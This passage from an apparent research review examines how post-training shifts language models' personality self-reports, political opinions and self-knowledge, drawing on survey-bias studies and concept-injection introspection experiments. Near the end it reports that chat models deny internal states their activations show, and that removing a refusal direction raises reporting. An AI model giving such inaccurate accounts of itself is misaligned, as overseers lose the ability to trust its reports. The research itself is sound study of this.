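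They then gave 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five behavioral tasks, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists would expect in people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen3 model, at 82%, was the only one clearly above chance. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no measurable effect on sycophancy.

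Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, found that a prompted personality did carry over to the social media posts a model wrote. The two results are compatible because writing a post in a cheerful voice is much like filling in a questionnaire as a cheerful person, while deciding how many cards to turn over is a different kind of task.

Han and colleagues didn't give the behavioral tasks to base models, so we can't tell whether post-training caused the mismatch between self-reports and behavior. They also didn't test OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints, so their results don't show which stage of post-training makes self-descriptions steadier and more favorable.

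The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) suggests that some undesirable traits come from pretraining, because they remain after safety tuning. This is weak evidence without the base model's scores, since the tuning data could also have introduced the traits.

### Which groups a model resembles

For opinions, researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. They compared the probabilities of the answer options with the shares of people who chose them, for the country as a whole and for 60 groups. For a question with $N$ options, the similarity is

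$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much probability has to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with davinci-003, which had RLHF:

| Group | davinci | davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | -0.111 |
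| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | -0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | -0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | -0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | -0.069 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while the tuned model, davinci-003, was closest to liberals and people with high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people. But davinci-003 was less similar than davinci to every group in the table, and its similarity to liberals only fell the least.

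One reason is that davinci-003 usually assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single option. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which is more uniform than even Democrats' answers. On religion, its answers still aligned with those of conservatives.

Human feedback doesn't always have this effect. AI21's feedback-tuned model still resembled the base models. The raters may explain the difference. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models match the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated. The researchers can't confirm that the same kind of people rated davinci-003's responses.

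The similarity score can also be the same for a model with a strong opinion and a model with none. Suppose 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of a group choose the four options on a scale. A model that always picks the group's favorite scores 0.75, and so does a model that gives each option 25%.

### Preferring the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that base models are much closer to having no opinion. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the answer labels biased every model, often toward the answer labeled A.

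To remove this bias, they averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. If a model gives A 80% of the probability whatever A stands for, "yes" gets 80% when it is listed first and 20% when it is listed second, which averages to 50%. After this adjustment, the base models of every size gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question, even the question of whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

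A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like the groups whose own answers are most evenly spread. In the polls that Santurkar and colleagues used, those groups were moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. The base models seemed to resemble these same groups, so the models' apparent opinions are probably an artifact of evenly spread answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberals after RLHF may be an artifact too. This is less convincing, because Santurkar and colleagues also shuffled the options and say that their results held. Tuned models respond more to a question's content, since their adjusted answers vary more from question to question. But even GPT-4, the model closest to the census, gave answers closer to the census than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions.

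### Political tests and open-ended text

Political test results are also hard to interpret for base models. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 tests to 24 chat models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most tests placed the chat models left of center and the base models near the center, where random answers also end up. About 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the chat models. When a reply seemed valid, another model matched it to one of the test's options. That model's choice agreed with Rozado's own reading for 93% of sampled chat-model replies but only 56% of sampled base-model replies. Rozado rightly calls the base-model results inconclusive.

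Test scores also don't distinguish moderate views from a mixture of left-wing and right-wing answers, because both can average out to the center. Rozado thinks the base models gave a mixture.

Open-ended text suggests that base models lean slightly left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Every chat model's text was closer in vocabulary to Democrats' speeches in Congress than to Republicans'. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. The base models' policy proposals and tone toward politicians also leaned mildly left, although a chat model judged both and may have been biased. The vocabulary measure doesn't rely on a model's judgment, but Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English.

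On this evidence, a base model may have a weak political lean that post-training strengthens. The base model's incoherent text could also hide a stronger lean, in which case post-training added less than it seems. Fine-tuning can shift a model's politics. In his 2024 experiments, Rozado used it to make one GPT-3.5 model left-wing and another right-wing, with about 7 million tokens of text each.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) cites earlier work in which post-training shifted models' political opinions relatively little. It couldn't check this result because it tested only post-trained models.

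### Whom a base model speaks for

One objection is that it makes no sense to ask how extraverted or left-wing a base model is, because opinions and personality traits belong to an individual and a base model can write as almost anyone. Comparing a base model with its chat version would then mean comparing many characters with one.

A simple formula makes the objection more precise. If $x$ is the prompt, $a$ an answer and $s$ a possible speaker, the base model's answer is a mixture:

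$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(a \mid s, x)$$

If half of the possible speakers rate "I am the life of the party" 1 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as for one speaker who always answers 3. Post-training can change the average by changing which speakers are likely, $P(s \mid x)$, or how a given speaker answers, $P(a \mid s, x)$. Comparing the base model's average score with the chat model's can't show which of these happened.

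Han and colleagues' finding that chat models give steadier answers has the same problem. The 27 answers from a base model may come from 27 different speakers. If post-training makes one speaker much more likely, the answers will vary less even if that speaker is no more consistent than before.

One reply to the objection is that researchers can sample a base model many times, treat the results as a population, and check whether the chat model falls within the range of those speakers and how unusual it is among them. This is a sensible comparison, but varied prompts don't guarantee varied speakers. If a base model answered the census questions as people drawn from any real population, it would mostly answer no when asked whether it had given birth in the past year. The base models' answers were spread evenly instead, which suggests that they weren't answering as anyone, at least in multiple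 choice.

A better sample would come from having the base model continue an interview in which one person answers every item on the questionnaire. The researcher could repeat this with hundreds of different openings, and could shuffle the answer options and include items with opposite meanings to check whether the model was only copying its earlier answers.

Even then, the result would depend on the openings. Interviews with nurses and posts from a gaming forum would give different populations, and neither is the base model's true personality. With this reply, the comparison is therefore valid, but only for a stated set of prompts.

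### Recognizing its own writing

Some facts about a model, such as whether it wrote a given text, don't depend on which character it plays. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether Llama 3 8B and its chat version could recognize their own writing. Each model was given a text written either by itself or by a person, and had to say whether the text was its own.

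The chat model was right between 52% and 66% of the time on four sets of texts, and significantly better than chance on three. The base model was right between 48% and 51% of the time, which is about chance. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably became familiar with its own output during post-training.

The model may be recognizing the style of chat models in general. When it had to pick out its own text from a pair, cutting both texts to the same length left it mostly unable to distinguish its own from another chat model's, though it could still distinguish its own from a person's.

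The base model also had a harder task, because it learned to write like people, so its text should be harder to tell from theirs. On two sets of news summaries, its own were longer than people's. It used this difference to tell them apart, but attributed the longer summary to someone else. A few labeled examples in the prompt might have corrected this without further training.

### Detecting an injected concept

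Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model has a different kind of self-knowledge, the ability to report a change a researcher makes to its activations. To get a vector for a word, he recorded a Claude model's activations on "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the vector to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as correct only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it.

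At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to have an injected thought. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing the model toward "yes".

Base models often claimed to detect an injection when there was none, and after Lindsey subtracted these false alarms, no base model scored above zero. Results also differed between production models and versions of them that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Each pair shared a base model, so post-training must have caused those differences.

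*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to a particular stage. In Olmo 3.1 32B, it was absent after pretraining and SFT and first appeared after DPO. To find out why, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs in different ways. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
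| SFT checkpoint, no further training | -11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | -21.8 |
| DPO with shuffled data | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | -13.5 |
| DPO on the base model, without SFT | +8.4 |

This is strong causal evidence that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses matters, since training the model to imitate the preferred ones had no such effect. The subject of the data mattered little, as any one type of preference data was enough to produce some detection, and the model didn't need training data about introspection.

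It is less clear that DPO created the underlying sensitivity. The SFT checkpoint's score of -11.5 means that it claimed an injection less often when there was one than when there was none, so the injection affected its answers, but in the wrong direction. The checkpoint trained on preferred responses also claimed an injection and named the right concept in 4.6% of injected trials, compared with 3.5% for the developers' own DPO checkpoint. The clearest change was a drop in false alarms to nearly zero.

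The mechanism in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B fits this reading. Some features in its later layers promote a default answer of "no". An injection activates features in earlier layers, which suppress the later ones and allow a "yes". The Gemma base model answered "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection, so it had no default "no" for an injection to override. The paper reports that the whole circuit is absent in base models, but DPO may have built it partly from sensitivities already in the base model.

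Post-training also makes chat models less likely to report what they detect. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from the Gemma chat model's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a 32B Qwen model. Its answers denied the injections, but its activations contained clear signs of them that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives.

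### Claims about consciousness and emotion

There seems to be no comparable study that follows claims about consciousness or emotion from a base model through each stage of post-training. Counting such claims in a base model would also mean little without stating the prompts, because the model will write about grief when continuing a diary and may deny all feeling when continuing a story about a robot.

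The closest evidence comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which proposes that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this suppresses true reports of injections. Fine-tuning chat models on preference pairs that favored affirming such states substantially increased detection of injections. A chat model's denial may therefore reflect its training more than anything it detects in itself, and so may an affirmation from a model trained to affirm.

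Lindsey's experiments show how little of such a claim researchers can currently check. When he injected vectors for "shutdown" or "appreciation" into Opus 4.1, the model sometimes claimed to have an emotional response. Because he had injected the vector himself, he could confirm that the injection had happened and that the model had named its topic. But he had no independent measure of emotion, so he couldn't check whether the model had the response it claimed.
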